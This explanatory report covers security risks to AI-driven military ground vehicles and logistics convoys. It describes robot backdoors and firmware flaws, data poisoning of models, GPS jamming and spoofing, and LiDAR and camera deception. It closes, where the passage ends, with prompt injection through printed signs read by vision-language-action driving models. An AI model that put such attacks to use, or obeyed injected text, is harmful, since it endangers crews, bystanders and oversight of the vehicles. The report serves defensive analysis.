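# Security risks of AI-driven ground vehicles and logistics convoys

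## What are autonomous ground vehicles and convoys, and what does AI do in them?

An uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle with no crew aboard. UGVs range from robots small enough for a soldier to throw into a room before entering it, to low cargo carriers that take ammunition forward and bring the wounded back, to full-size army trucks driven by a computer. A person may drive the vehicle remotely, its own software may drive it, or the two may share the driving. UGVs were used for bomb disposal and mine clearing in the wars in Iraq and Syria, but their large-scale use for supply is newer. In that role, they carry water, food, batteries and ammunition to troops along routes that an enemy watches, mines and attacks from the air.

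"Autonomous" is narrower than "uncrewed", though people often use the two interchangeably. *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned* (Luber and Navas, 2025), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, defines an autonomous ground vehicle as a robotic vehicle that can do some or all of its work without direct human input. A robot that a soldier steers by video is therefore an uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) but not an autonomous one. The definition is broad enough to include a truck that only keeps its distance from the truck in front. For security, it is more useful to ask what the human still does and what the vehicle needs to keep moving. A remotely driven robot needs its link to the operator, while a self-driving truck may continue without one but depends on sensors, an estimate of its own position and software that nobody aboard can override.

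### Who does the driving

Teleoperation means driving a vehicle from a distance over a radio or satellite link. The operator watches video from the vehicle's cameras and controls the steering and throttle. The operator also makes every judgement about the terrain, so the vehicle may carry no AI. The link has to hold for the whole trip. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, writes that many early Ukrainian robots were built for a control range of two to five kilometres, while supply and evacuation routes now reach 15 to 20 kilometres and sometimes further. Twenty kilometres takes 80 minutes at the usual top speed of 15 kilometres an hour, and the real pace can be far slower. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a Bizon robot needed 12 hours to travel about 12 kilometres each way and fetch one casualty. To keep control over such distances, crews switch among radio,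 the Starlink satellite service, fibre-optic cable and relay drones. Each extra vehicle generally needs another operator.

A leader-follower convoy is a column in which driverless trucks follow the path of a lead vehicle, usually a crewed one, so it needs fewer drivers. The lead truck can transmit its track as a string of positions, the followers can track the vehicle ahead with their own sensors, or the convoy can use both methods. The crew in front chooses the route, judges whether a bridge will hold and notices freshly dug earth at the roadside. Software in the following trucks only has to stay on the trail, hold the gap and stop for obstacles. In 2017, the US Army's vehicle research centre began fitting robotic driving kits to Palletized Load System trucks, heavy lorries that load their own cargo. Luber and Navas consider the idea proven to be feasible.

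With preset waypoints, a person marks a series of points on a map before departure, and the software drives from each to the next without a lead vehicle to follow. Systems vary in how well they can steer around obstacles. The person then watches, ready to take over. According to Bidochko, most Ukrainian systems described as autonomous are of this type, keeping to a predetermined path or avoiding simple obstacles while operators make the important decisions.

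Fuller autonomy begins when a person gives only a destination and some limits, such as areas to avoid, and the software picks the route and changes it on the way. One supervisor could then look after several vehicles. A single mission may mix modes of control. Luber and Navas describe scout vehicles that drive themselves to a vantage point, where a human operator takes over the sensor or the weapon. A truck might follow waypoints for ten kilometres and signal for a remote driver to take over when it gets stuck. Because the same vehicle can switch between self-driving and remote control within minutes, "autonomous" is best read as describing a function at a given moment.

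### One supply run through the autonomy stack

Suppose a truck has to carry ammunition and water 12 kilometres from a depot to an infantry company. The first eight kilometres are on a paved road and the last four are on a dirt track through woodland. A logistics officer enters the destination and marks the areas to avoid. The autonomy stack, a set of software layers, then senses the surroundings, locates the vehicle, interprets the scene, plans a path and steers. Makers divide this work differently and publish little about how, but the textbook arrangement is as follows.

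An autonomous vehicle first has to sense its surroundings. Cameras capture colour and texture but don't measure distance directly, and they work poorly in darkness, dust and glare. LiDAR (laser ranging) measures distance by sending out a laser pulse and timing its reflection. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time out and back, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has hit something 30 metres away. Many thousands of pulses a second build up a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar works on the same principle with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it copes better with dust and fog and directly measures how fast an object is approaching. Ordinary code, made up of rules that one programmer wrote and another can read, usually turns these raw signals into images and points.

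The truck also needs its position, which a satellite receiver calculates from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites, usually to within a few metres. Trees and hillsides can block those signals and an enemy can jam them, so the truck also carries an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation to estimate the truck's movement since the last reliable satellite position. Small measurement errors quickly make this estimate inaccurate. A constant error b in the measured acceleration becomes a position error of ½bt² after time t, so an error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the estimate 18 metres out after one minute.

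A program, typically some form of Kalman filter, blends the satellite fix with the inertial estimate and gives more weight to the one with the smaller expected error. If the satellite fix has a typical error of three metres and the inertial estimate one of one metre, the weights are proportional to the inverse squares of the errors, 1/9 to 1, and the blended position lies nine-tenths of the way from the satellite fix to the inertial estimate. All of this is ordinary code, but some vehicles add vision-based navigation, which compares camera images with landmarks or earlier frames and may use learned models. Luber and Navas write that advanced vehicles can work without GPS in this way.

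Most of the AI is in the next layer, which interprets the scene. A learned model labels each part of a camera frame as track, grass, water, tree trunk, person or another category. Another model may draw a box round each vehicle or pedestrian and attach a confidence score. Simple geometry can do some of this without learning, such as flagging anything that stands more than 30 centimetres above the ground. But a bush and a boulder can produce similar laser points, and the truck can drive through only the bush. The layer usually produces a grid of the ground ahead, with a score for how hard each square is to cross.

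Path planning is then largely a search for the route across the grid with the lowest total penalty, and ordinary code handles it well. Suppose the direct line to the next bend crosses 20 metres of tall grass, which carries a penalty of 5 per metre because grass hides ditches, while the track loops round over 60 metres at 1 per metre. The direct line totals 100 and the track 60, so the program takes the track. If the perception model mislabels the grass as track, the direct line totals 20, and the truck drives into the grass. The planning code worked as written both times. The mistake came from the learned model one layer earlier, so an engineer who tested only the planner would not find it.

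The last step is control. Many times a second, ordinary code compares the vehicle's actual position and heading with the planned path and corrects the steering angle, throttle and brakes through electrically driven actuators. Designers often keep an emergency stop separate from everything else and as simple as possible. Some developers now replace several of these layers with one large learned model that turns camera images almost directly into steering commands. This removes much of the hand-written code and some of the places where an engineer could look for a fault.

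The eight paved kilometres are much the easier part of the run. A highway has lane markings, a fairly even surface and other drivers who mostly obey the rules, and a company can map it in detail beforehand so the software can compare sensor readings with the map. Luber and Navas call on-road technology highly mature and point to driverless haul trucks that run continuously on private roads in the Permian Basin, the oil region of Texas and New Mexico. The woodland track has no lanes. A dark patch may be a shadow or a hole, and LiDAR has trouble with holes because its beam arrives at a shallow angle and may not reach the bottom. Cameras can't measure how much weight mud will bear. Rain or shelling can make yesterday's map wrong, and the software has far fewer labelled pictures of cratered forest to learn from than of city streets.

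Luber and Navas also report that the core software of commercial highway trucks worked on a military pickup. This is decent evidence that the technology transfers but weak evidence about its reliability, and it comes from a paper whose first recommendation is that the Department of Defense stop buying vehicles without autonomy. Experience in Ukraine is less encouraging. Bidochko writes that platforms that do well on test ranges often first encounter their hardest terrain in combat, and that a vehicle suited to a town may fail in dense woodland. Her point concerns wheels, tracks and ground clearance at least as much as software, but training data has the same weakness because it covers only the places where it was collected.

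### Models, weights and the newer kinds of AI

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote out. A toy version might score a patch of ground for drivability as

s = w₁ × smoothness + w₂ × greenness + w₃ × height above the track.

The three w's are its weights. Training begins with arbitrary weights. The training program runs the model on thousands of patches that people have labelled, and after each batch it changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where L measures the error and η, a small number, sets the size of the change. Real perception models have millions or billions of weights and far more complicated formulas, but they are trained on the same principle. For practical purposes the finished weights are the model, a file that a supplier can copy, sell or alter. Engineers find out what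 a model does mainly by running it, because nobody can read a billion weights the way a programmer can read a line of ordinary code that applies the brakes for any object within five metres.

Most companies fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further for a particular job, rather than train one from scratch. A firm might take a model that already recognises cars and pedestrians in city streets and train it on pictures of mud, wire and tree stumps. This changes the model's weights somewhat, but much of what it learned earlier remains, including any faults.

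Developers of vehicle AI increasingly start with a foundation model, a large, general model that can be adapted for many different products. The same model, trained on a wide range of images and text, could be fine-tuned separately for a cargo truck, a warehouse robot and a drone made by three companies that have never dealt with each other.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a machine. An operator could type "follow the track to the tree line and stop behind the second truck", and the model would produce steering and speed commands without a separate program to rate how hard the terrain is to cross. This would be useful to soldiers who have no time to place waypoints. Unlike with a conventional perception model, the written instruction is also an input that can change what the vehicle does.

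### What is in use in late 2026

The ground robots that armies use in large numbers mostly run by remote control or on preset paths, and the more autonomous vehicles are mostly prototypes. Nearly all the evidence about the robots used in large numbers comes from Ukraine, and much of the evidence about the more autonomous vehicles comes from the United States.

Ukrainian ground robots completed a record 31,398 missions in October 2026, according to Defence Ministry figures reported in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). That is more than four times January's 7,511. Monthly counts in the news site LB.ua's *Наземні роботи Сил оборони вперше виконали понад 30 тисяч місій за місяць* (2026) rise every month from January and add up to roughly 171,000 for the ten months. The Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* describes a move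 from one-off battlefield experiments to thousands of vehicles within two years.

The ministry is the only source for the totals. Units log completed missions in Delta, the army's battlefield-management software, and earn points to spend on equipment, which gives them a reason to log everything they can. Bidochko writes that the points system verifies sorties before crediting them. The ministry has also slightly revised its numbers. Its *Robots at work* (2026) put August at 25,143, and the later series has 25,136. A greater limitation is that the totals count a long run under fire and a short trip with a few crates equally, and don't record who or what was driving.

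The ministry counted 167 units with ground robots in March 2026, up from 67 the previous November, according to *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026). By 20 August it had placed contracts for more than 22,000 vehicles during the year, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025, according to its *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026). Some of these vehicles may not have been built yet.

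Ground robots in Ukraine are used mainly to haul supplies. Small attack drones have made the area near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, so robots travel between the last point a truck can reach and the soldiers in the trenches. Bidochko reports that about 19 of every 20 robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade are logistics or evacuation, and that monthly deliveries by robot rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons in January 2026. Tencore, a manufacturer that has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots to the Ukrainian forces, told Janes that only "a very small number" serve in combat roles (Rozouvan, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in "small numbers" in combat roles*, 2026).

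Losses are heavy. One brigade that works with Tencore was losing two to five robots a day in late 2025, and six robots were lost trying to reach a trapped soldier before a seventh brought him out. Bidochko cites the head of Ark Robotics, who estimates that no more than 1 percent of technological systems in combat are truly autonomous. This is one executive's guess and covers more than ground vehicles, but it fits her own account of operators who steer by video for hours.

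American forces have used fewer vehicles but pursued more ambitious software. The US Army's most widely used robot of the past decade, a mine-clearing machine called the Common Robotic System-Heavy, belongs to a remote-controlled family with at best limited self-navigation. Troops sent it only into areas that combat units had already secured. The more autonomous projects are nearly all prototypes. In August 2025 the Army signed its Unmanned Systems (UxS) Autonomy agreements, worth about $15.5 million in total, with Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI. Each firm was to put its commercial driving software on the Army's Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light open troop carrier, for soldiers to evaluate in May 2026 (John, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*, 2025). OTA stands for "other transaction authority", which lets the Department of Defense sign flexible contracts outside the ordinary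 procurement rules, mainly for prototypes.

Project Sustainment is closer to the supply run described above. It aims to automate deliveries along dangerous routes with medium-sized robotic vehicles. According to FW-MAG's *US Army selects 5 for Project SUSTAINMENT*, the contracts last 18 months. American Rheinmetall is responsible for the autonomy architecture, AM General for the vehicle, Carnegie Robotics for the perception and navigation sensors, HDT Robotics for the modular robots, and Stratom for cargo handling. Defense Daily's *Army Picks Companies For New Autonomous Logistics, Breaching Prototyping Efforts* classes the project as prototyping. Shephard Media (2026), writing from the Army's main trade show in October, called it the largest opportunity in the market for big uncrewed vehicles, where concrete opportunities are still few.

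Two related Army programmes are also still at the prototype stage. Infantry Last Tactical Mile is meant to supply forward infantry and evacuate the wounded. The Army chose six firms for it, all under prototype agreements, according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program*. Breaking Defense also reported that the Army ordered eight prototypes each from HDT and Rheinmetall for the second version of its robotic "mule", the Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport, and planned a production contract for up to 2,195 vehicles in late fiscal 2027. The Army has picked a winner for its heavy-truck programme, the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System, but has not fielded any of the trucks. In May 2025 it paused its Robotic Combat Vehicle programme, two months after choosing Textron's design.

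The Marine Corps has moved beyond prototypes. In June 2026, Military Times reported, Overland AI received a $20 million production contract for about a dozen autonomous vehicles, with delivery in about nine months, around March 2027. The vehicles will first resupply a mobile counter-drone system. Overland's chief executive, Byron Boots, called his company the first ground-autonomy provider to hold a production agreement with the US military as prime contractor. That doesn't mean its vehicles are the military's first uncrewed ground vehicles to reach production, because Luber and Navas had listed the Marines' ROGUE Fires, an uncrewed anti-ship missile carrier, as in production a year earlier.

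Two of Overland's machines took part in the African Lion 2026 exercise with American airborne troops and Marine engineers, according to Forecast International's *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Rewriting the Rules of War* (2026). Conditions in an exercise are much less harsh than on the road to Pokrovsk. Many American ground robots are also more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys, as Croxton notes in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* (2026).

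A few companies supply several of the American programmes. Overland AI is in the UxS agreements, the last-mile project, a parallel effort on breaching obstacles and the Marine contract, and its software also runs on General Dynamics' version of the robotic mule and on Textron's Ripsaw M5. Forterra is in three of the same projects. Carnegie Robotics supplies sensors to Project Sustainment and, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*, will also lead the autonomy work on the Army's heavy logistics trucks. Vehicles with the same supplier do not necessarily run the same model, since a firm may train separate ones for a two-ton buggy and a heavy truck, and the contract announcements do not give that detail.

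## Why do homeland security officials worry about these vehicles?

Before an army can send a brigade overseas, it has to move the brigade across its own country. Trucks drive to a seaport on public highways, freight trains carry the tanks, and civilian dockworkers load the ships. An adversary could delay the brigade by disrupting a rail yard, a port terminal or a haulage firm's dispatch system. If driverless trucks do some of the hauling, an adversary could also disrupt their software. The Pentagon uses the term "contested logistics" for supplying troops while an enemy tries to prevent it. Heidi Shyu, then the department's head of research and engineering, called it "a big issue" in August 2024, according to Lopez (2024), in *DOD Needs Solutions for the Proliferation of Autonomous Vehicles, Defense Official Says*. She also said uncrewed systems were already intruding on American bases, though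 her remarks about stopping them mainly concerned aircraft.

Homeland security officials worry about more than army trucks. Police forces, warehouses, factories and power plants now use ground robots with much the same sensors, radios and machine-learning software, and many of the cheapest robots are Chinese.

### The hearing of 17 March 2026

The fullest public discussion of the subject took place on 17 March 2026, when a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on two Chinese companies, the AI developer DeepSeek and Unitree, which makes four-legged and humanoid robots. Four witnesses submitted written statements. Fenkell (2026) spoke for Scale AI, which sells data for training AI models. Matthew Malchano runs software and security at Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot dog Spot. Michael Robbins heads the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), the industry's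 trade body. Rush Doshi, of Georgetown University and the Council on Foreign Relations, worked at the National Security Council from 2021 to 2024.

Doshi made the most direct link to military movement. He cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that had broken into the networks of American infrastructure companies. US agencies and their closest allies assessed that Chinese state hackers were preparing to disrupt such networks in a crisis or war. Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser, reasoned that spying could not explain the break-ins, because water utilities and civilian airports hold little worth stealing. Jen Easterly, then the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said such attacks would aim partly to "deter our ability to marshal military might". None of this evidence concerned driverless vehicles, but Doshi argued that Chinese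 robots, electric vehicles and drones could give the same attackers new ways into ports, energy plants and defence suppliers.

Malchano listed five local agencies that had recently adopted Chinese robot dogs, including the police departments of Topeka, Kansas, and Port St. Lucie, Florida. He also said one American company uses rebranded Unitree robots for city deliveries, so customers may not recognise the maker. In a May 2025 letter, 24 House members had already complained that robots linked to the Chinese military were in American prisons (Fang, 2025, *Bipartisan Lawmakers Call for Federal Investigations Into Chinese Robotics Company*).

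Robbins sorted the danger into three risks: data exposure, remote disruption and persistent access.

The data risk comes from the vehicles' normal operation. A robot has to record its surroundings to move through them, and over months the recordings add up to a map of a building and a schedule of what happens inside it. A cargo truck would similarly build up a record of depots, routes and delivery times. Robbins raised the same concern about Chinese laser sensors, which his association had seen at Kennedy Airport and Penn Station in New York.

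Remote disruption is when an outsider exploits a flaw in the vehicles' software, radio link or cloud management service to watch, steer or stop them. A half-ton vehicle under an attacker's control can leak files, as an office computer can, but it can also block a gate or hit someone.

A maker has persistent access to a robot through the channels it uses to send updates and diagnose faults. These channels usually stay open after the sale, so an inspection at delivery doesn't cover software the maker may install later.

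DeepSeek received less attention as a robotics problem, but Robbins warned that cheap Chinese models might become the "brains" of cheap Chinese robots. Fenkell listed data poisoning and backdoors among the dangers of relying on Chinese training data, but he described no case of anyone poisoning a robot's model.

### What Boston Dynamics asked for, and who could provide it

Malchano asked Congress to direct CISA to conduct a national security evaluation of robots from adversary countries in American industry and government. He wrote that private researchers had found backdoors and other weaknesses in particular products, but that their work consisted of "one-off studies", and he knew of no comprehensive government study. Doshi went further, proposing that CISA require operators of critical infrastructure to report every Chinese robot they use and that audits of those robots be mandatory.

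His proposal would need new powers, because CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, mostly advises. Slides by Gilbert (2022) list its services as threat intelligence, malware analysis, security assessments, exercises and help coordinating incident response. CISA can give binding orders to civilian federal agencies, but a port operator or trucking company is generally free to ignore its advice. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), also part of Homeland Security, can issue binding security directives to transport operators and has done so for railways and pipelines. The Department of Transportation is responsible for safety. Its highway safety agency sets vehicle standards, can order recalls and grants exemptions, including one for Nuro's driverless delivery vehicle in 2020. The Department of Defense is responsible for the vehicles it buys and the bases they leave from.

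A driverless army truck on a public highway complicates this division of responsibilities. Defense chooses the truck's software, but the supplier may sell similar software to commercial hauliers, whose trucks Transportation oversees for safety and TSA for security. CISA may be the first agency to learn of a flaw in both products and still be unable to make either owner fix it. In 2025, lawmakers who wanted an investigation of Unitree wrote to Defense, Commerce and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves radio equipment for sale, but not to Homeland Security (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

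CISA does not appear to have published the broad evaluation that Malchano requested. Its public work on robots deals with one flaw at a time. Less than three weeks before the hearing, CISA assessed a weakness in how Unitree protects its firmware, the software built into the robot. MITRE's *Unitree UPK files Hard-Coded Key* (2026) records CISA's judgement that a working demonstration of the attack existed, that attackers could not readily automate it, and that it could give them total control if it succeeded.

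Other CISA advisories in 2026 covered factory robots from the Danish company Universal Robots, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, and robots from Yarbo. The Yarbo case illustrates remote disruption. According to ToolsLib, a software site, every copy of Yarbo's phone app contained the same password for the company's cloud service. Anyone who extracted the password could read live data from Yarbo robots worldwide and, with a robot's serial number, reportedly send that robot commands.

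A group of agencies convened by the White House made the government's general judgement on foreign robots and sent it to the FCC as a formal finding on 27 July 2026 (FCC, 2026). According to the FCC's summary, the group found that foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" pose two unacceptable risks, a supply-chain weakness that could disrupt economic and national security and a cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security is among the agencies the law recognises for such findings, so CISA's staff may have contributed.

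The finding was the basis for restricting imports of new models, not for testing the robots already in use. Models that the FCC approved earlier remain on sale and in use, including any that a police department bought last year. Homeland Security also cannot grant exemptions for robots. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* notes that only the Department of Defense can clear a robot as safe, whereas either department can clear routers and power inverters. A House bill, the *GUARD Act of 2026*, would give a national security agency one year to decide whether certain humanoid and four-legged robots pose an unacceptable risk, but that agency need not be CISA.

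### CISA's list of threats

CISA published its *Autonomous Ground Vehicle Security Guide* in autumn 2021, well before the hearing (Construction Equipment, *Cybersecurity Agency Creates Guide to Autonomous Vehicle Security*, 2021). The guide, written for security chiefs at organisations that run driverless trucks, shuttles and delivery vehicles, lists threats to those vehicles. It divides each attack into the attacker's way in, the system attacked, the harm and the real-world result, and applies this scheme to six scenarios.

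| CISA's scenario | Way in | Feared result |
|---|---|---|
| Network break-in | An intruder brings malware into a control room | Loss of company data and of access to vehicles |
| Supply-chain tampering | An insider at a supplier alters circuit boards | Vehicles fail and deliveries stop |
| Fleet shutdown | A criminal gets into the anti-theft system and reports every vehicle stolen | The whole fleet stops working properly |
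| Keyless theft | A thief near the yard intercepts a key signal | Stolen or disabled vehicles |
| Sensor deception | Someone alters a road sign with paint or stickers | A collision, a traffic jam or a halt |
| Ramming | An attacker with access to the vehicle takes over its controls | A crash, or an attack on a crowd |

The scenarios are hypothetical, and CISA does not estimate how likely they are. Several require someone beside the vehicle or inside the company. Much of the advice in CISA's guide is therefore about locked yards, key fobs and unfamiliar devices plugged into the diagnostic port. The guide also recommends regular software updates and security tests of firmware and hardware.

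For a convoy, the fleet shutdown is probably the most serious of the six scenarios. The attacker never has to approach a truck, because one false entry in a database could trigger a feature the owner installed as protection and stop every vehicle. The list is also dated. Its supply-chain scenario involves a doctored circuit board, and none of the six involves an AI model trained to misbehave.

### The flaws in Unitree's robots

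Private security researchers found the best-known flaw in the Go1, a Unitree robot dog, and formally catalogued it in March 2025. *Gli Stati Uniti vietano l'importazione di robot stranieri* (2026), an article on the Italian technology site TuttoTech, describes it as a backdoor in the firmware. When switched on, the robot automatically connected to a cloud "tunnel" managed from China, and anyone with the right digital key could use the tunnel to take complete control of the robot. Robbins said the tunnel gave access to camera feeds and control functions without the user's authorisation. The researchers later confirmed that vulnerable robots were running on the networks of MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Waterloo. According to the TuttoTech article, Unitree never released a firmware patch.

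Six months later, researchers made a second discovery, an attack they named UniPwn. It worked over Bluetooth and gave full control of the computer inside four newer models, the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. It could also spread as a worm, with a compromised robot finding other Unitree robots nearby and taking them over without any action by their owners. In a warehouse with 30 such robots within range of one another, an intruder would need to reach only one to take over the rest. Doshi also cited research showing that Unitree humanoids sent data to servers in China every five minutes.

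None of the four witnesses reported Unitree's side of these findings, but it is better documented in a case from later in 2026. On 27 August the researcher Olivier Laflamme described how he had taken full control of a G1 from Bluetooth range, without a password. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that part of the problem lay in Unitree's cloud service, which gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. Unitree corrected this in July, before Laflamme published, and released new firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack. Laflamme praised the company's quick response and earned $6,700 from bug-reporting rewards. He has not checked the new firmware himself. He also claimed that the attack could spread between robots, but he tested this with only two robots in one room. The official record, INCIBE's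 *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), rates the flaw's severity at 8.7 out of 10.

Two flaws date from February 2026. One allowed an intruder on the same network as a Go2 robot to place code on it without logging in, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026). The other is the firmware weakness that CISA assessed before the hearing. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), by AHA!, the security group that disclosed the weakness, traces it to a fixed encryption key. An outsider could use the key to alter an update, and the robot would accept the altered version as genuine. However, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), nobody had publicly shown a way to install such an update without the owner's knowledge.

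### How strong is the case?

Both Chinese and American robots have security flaws. The American company Ghost Robotics makes the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces and security teams use. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, has published two sets of flaws in it. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (INCIBE, 2025) lists three, one of them critical, and *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (INCIBE, 2026) adds three more of high severity. In the 2026 set, anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without logging in, watch through its cameras, steer it or trigger its emergency stop. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network shut out the real operator. Modern Robotics & A.I. wrote in December 2026 that INCIBE still listed no fix.

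A new public database of weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software also suggests that weak security is common across the industry. Of its 255 records specific to robots, 167 describe a flaw that an attacker could use over a network without a login or any action by the user, and only 127 had a confirmed fix. The records reflect what researchers chose to examine and report, so they can't be used to judge which country's robots are safest.

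Three of the four witnesses also represented businesses with something to gain. Malchano wrote in a statement that Spot dominated the research market from 2020 to 2022 and that cheaper Chinese robots, particularly Unitree's, have since taken it over. Robbins, whose members include Boston Dynamics, asked Congress to stop federal agencies from buying Chinese ground robots and to support American manufacturers. Fenkell of Scale AI, which sells robot training data, asked for a study of the risks of Chinese training data. Beijing responded to the July restrictions by accusing the United States of protectionism, according to Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026).

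A witness's commercial motive does not disprove a backdoor, and Doshi, who did not represent a company, reached similar conclusions. But the testimonies are less independent than they look. Robbins and Doshi cite the same Axios article about the Go1, and Malchano relies on press reports and other people's research. None of the three presents his own security test of a Unitree robot.

There is less evidence about intent. Robbins and Doshi base their argument mainly on Chinese law, which requires companies to help the intelligence services on request. Doshi adds that a company could not reveal such a request. This is a sound reason to keep a Chinese robot out of a naval base, because a buyer cannot see an order that arrives after delivery, but it is not evidence that anyone in Beijing ordered the tunnel in the Go1. Manufacturers often build remote-support channels into their products, and one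 that engineers had forgotten to remove could look much the same from outside. A tunnel that opens for anyone with the key would also be a poor tool for spies, since their rivals could use it too. But a clever intelligence service would want its backdoor to look like a mistake. Malchano says that tampering by the manufacturer can be "practically impossible to rule out". That is true of every manufacturer, though the law and the incentives differ between countries.

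Fewer attacks than flaws have been demonstrated. Laflamme took over a robot in a test, which shows that the method worked on his equipment. Outside the laboratory, an engineer building his own app for a DJI robot vacuum accidentally gained access to about 7,000 others in 24 countries through the maker's servers. Hostile use is harder to find. Despite its title, Rescana's *Critical Active Exploitation Alert* on the G1 flaws reports use only by researchers, with no known use by criminals or state hackers at the time of writing. Volt Typhoon's break-ins were hostile, but they targeted the computer networks of infrastructure companies.

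The feared attacks go well beyond this record. Malchano described how intruders could halt a security patrol or a production line. Daily Sabah's *US bans new Chinese robots, power inverters over security concerns* quotes an FCC warning about people who might "remotely commandeer the robots". Doshi wrote that sabotaged industrial robots, electric vehicles and drones could cause catastrophic damage. The flaws that researchers have found make each of these attacks technically plausible, but the witnesses gave no example of an attacker carrying one out with a ground robot.

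Neither the four statements nor CISA's guide cites a confirmed case of anyone sabotaging an autonomous convoy. Such convoys are still rare, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of how well they would resist an attack. The Unitree findings are also weak evidence about army trucks, which run different software from different suppliers, though a truck with a wireless setup mode or a cloud account could have similar vulnerabilities. Tests on military software would be more informative, and researchers at Mississippi State University are working on them, according to CAVS's *Understanding And Preparing For Cyber Threats To Uncrewed Vehicle Systems*. They are evaluating several military-relevant autonomy stacks and looking for ways to detect an attack on a vehicle's sensors and help the soldier operating it respond.

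## How can jamming, false signals or a lost link defeat a convoy?

A driverless truck depends on timing signals from satellites, light and laser reflections from the scene ahead, radio messages from other trucks and, often, commands from an operator. An enemy who blocks or forges any of these can stop a convoy or send it the wrong way without tampering with its software or having an accomplice at the factory. Most such attacks need equipment near the route.

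### Satellite positioning

Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise. Satellite positioning is an easy target because its signals come from about 20,000 kilometres away, and received power falls with the square of distance. Ignoring antennas and terrain, a jammer one kilometre from the truck that transmits at the same power as the satellite produces a signal 400 million (20,000²) times stronger. The receiver then loses its position fix, and the truck must rely on its inertial unit. With the small acceleration error used earlier, its position estimate is 450 metres off after five minutes. Counting wheel turns slows this drift but is less reliable in mud, where wheels slip.

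Spoofing means sending counterfeit satellite signals that the receiver accepts as genuine. The receiver converts arrival times into distances, so a forged delay of 100 nanoseconds makes a satellite seem 30 metres further away. Software can easily reject a sudden jump in position, because no truck moves 200 metres in a second. A false position that drifts from the true one by half a metre a second is much harder to notice, and after two minutes it is wrong by 60 metres.

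Combining satellite positioning with other sensors gives only limited protection against false signals. In 2020 Junjie Shen and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, added forged satellite positions to sensor recordings from real drives. They assumed the attacker could follow the car and track its position. Their attack exploited moments when the other sensors' readings were less certain and the program combining them gave more weight to the satellite data. It took the simulated car off the road in at least 97 percent of attempts. A real attacker would also have to get the forged signals into a moving vehicle's receiver.

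The effect of spoofing on a convoy depends on which trucks receive the forged signals. Suppose the signals shift every truck's estimated position 20 metres east. The lead truck transmits a track that is 20 metres out, but the followers' estimates of their own positions are out by the same amount, so the errors cancel and the column stays on the leader's path. If only the followers receive the forged signals, they drive 20 metres to one side of the leader's path. A truck that follows only preset waypoints also goes off course, because there is no leader's error to cancel its own.

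The usual defences against jamming and false satellite signals are antennas that suppress signals from the jammer's direction, encrypted military signals, and checks of the satellite position against maps, cameras and wheel sensors. An enemy can't forge an encrypted signal but can still jam it or rebroadcast a recording. A follower that tracks the truck ahead with its own sensors can hold its place without a satellite fix.

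A vehicle that loses its communications link can also lose track of its position. A Ukrainian officer told Politico that his unit relies on Starlink to control and navigate its Hornet attack drones, according to Antena 3's *Ucrainenii spun că oprirea sau restricționarea Starlink echivalează cu „un atac nuclear”*.

### Cameras and LiDAR

An attacker with a laser can forge the reflections LiDAR uses to detect obstacles. A false pulse that reaches the sensor 100 nanoseconds after it fires appears as an obstacle 15 metres ahead. Enough false pulses can also hide a real obstacle. In 2025, Takami Sato and colleagues, from the University of California, Irvine, and Keio University in Japan, tested this on a car moving at 60 kilometres an hour, using equipment that tracked it from up to 110 metres away. In at least 96 percent of attempts, they kept an obstacle hidden until the car was about 20 metres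 from it, roughly its braking distance. They had to aim continuously at the sensor and know the timing of its scan, which would be difficult on a battlefield.

Cameras are easier to disturb. Glare, smoke or mud on the lens can blind them. Paint or stickers on a road sign can also make a model misread it, which is one of CISA's six scenarios.

Designers usually have the truck compare several sensors, but they must decide what it should do when the sensors disagree. Suppose it has a camera, a LiDAR and a radar. If it brakes whenever one of them detects an obstacle, an attacker can stop it by fooling one sensor. If it brakes only when two agree, a single false reflection no longer stops it, but once dust has blinded the camera, an attacker can cause a crash by hiding an obstacle from either remaining sensor. A highway operator can choose the first rule and accept some needless stops, but on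 a road under fire, a needless stop may be what the enemy wants.

### Written signs that models take for orders

A conventional perception model can recognise a stop sign but ignores most other writing, whereas a vision-language model can read whatever text is in view. A truck driven by a vision-language-action model (VLA) would receive its orders as text and see more text through its cameras, and current models do not reliably distinguish the two. Researchers call text that exploits this confusion a prompt injection. An attacker can put one on a printed sign without any access to the vehicle.

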